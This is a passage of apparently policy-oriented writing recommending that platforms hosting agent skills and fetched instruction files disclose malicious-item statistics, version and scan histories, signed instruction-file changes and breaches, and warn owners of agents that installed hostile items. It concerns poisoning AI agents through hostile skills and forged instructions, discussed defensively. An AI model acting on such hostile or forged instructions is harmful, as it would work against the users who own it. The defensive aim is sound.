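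- the number of accounts behind the malicious items, and the share that comes from the ten most active
- how long malicious items stayed up, and how many agents fetched or installed them before their removal
- every version of a skill, with its date and scan results, and a list of withdrawn versions that software can check automatically
- advance notice of changes to any instruction file that agents fetch, with a cryptographic signature so that agents can reject a forged one
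- security breaches, including when the exposure began and whether the platform replaced the affected keys

A platform worried about helping attackers evade its scanners can keep the exact detection patterns secret and still publish definitions, error rates and totals.

When a platform removes a hostile item, it should also directly warn the owners of any agents it knows have fetched it. Removal protects only agents that haven't fetched the item yet.
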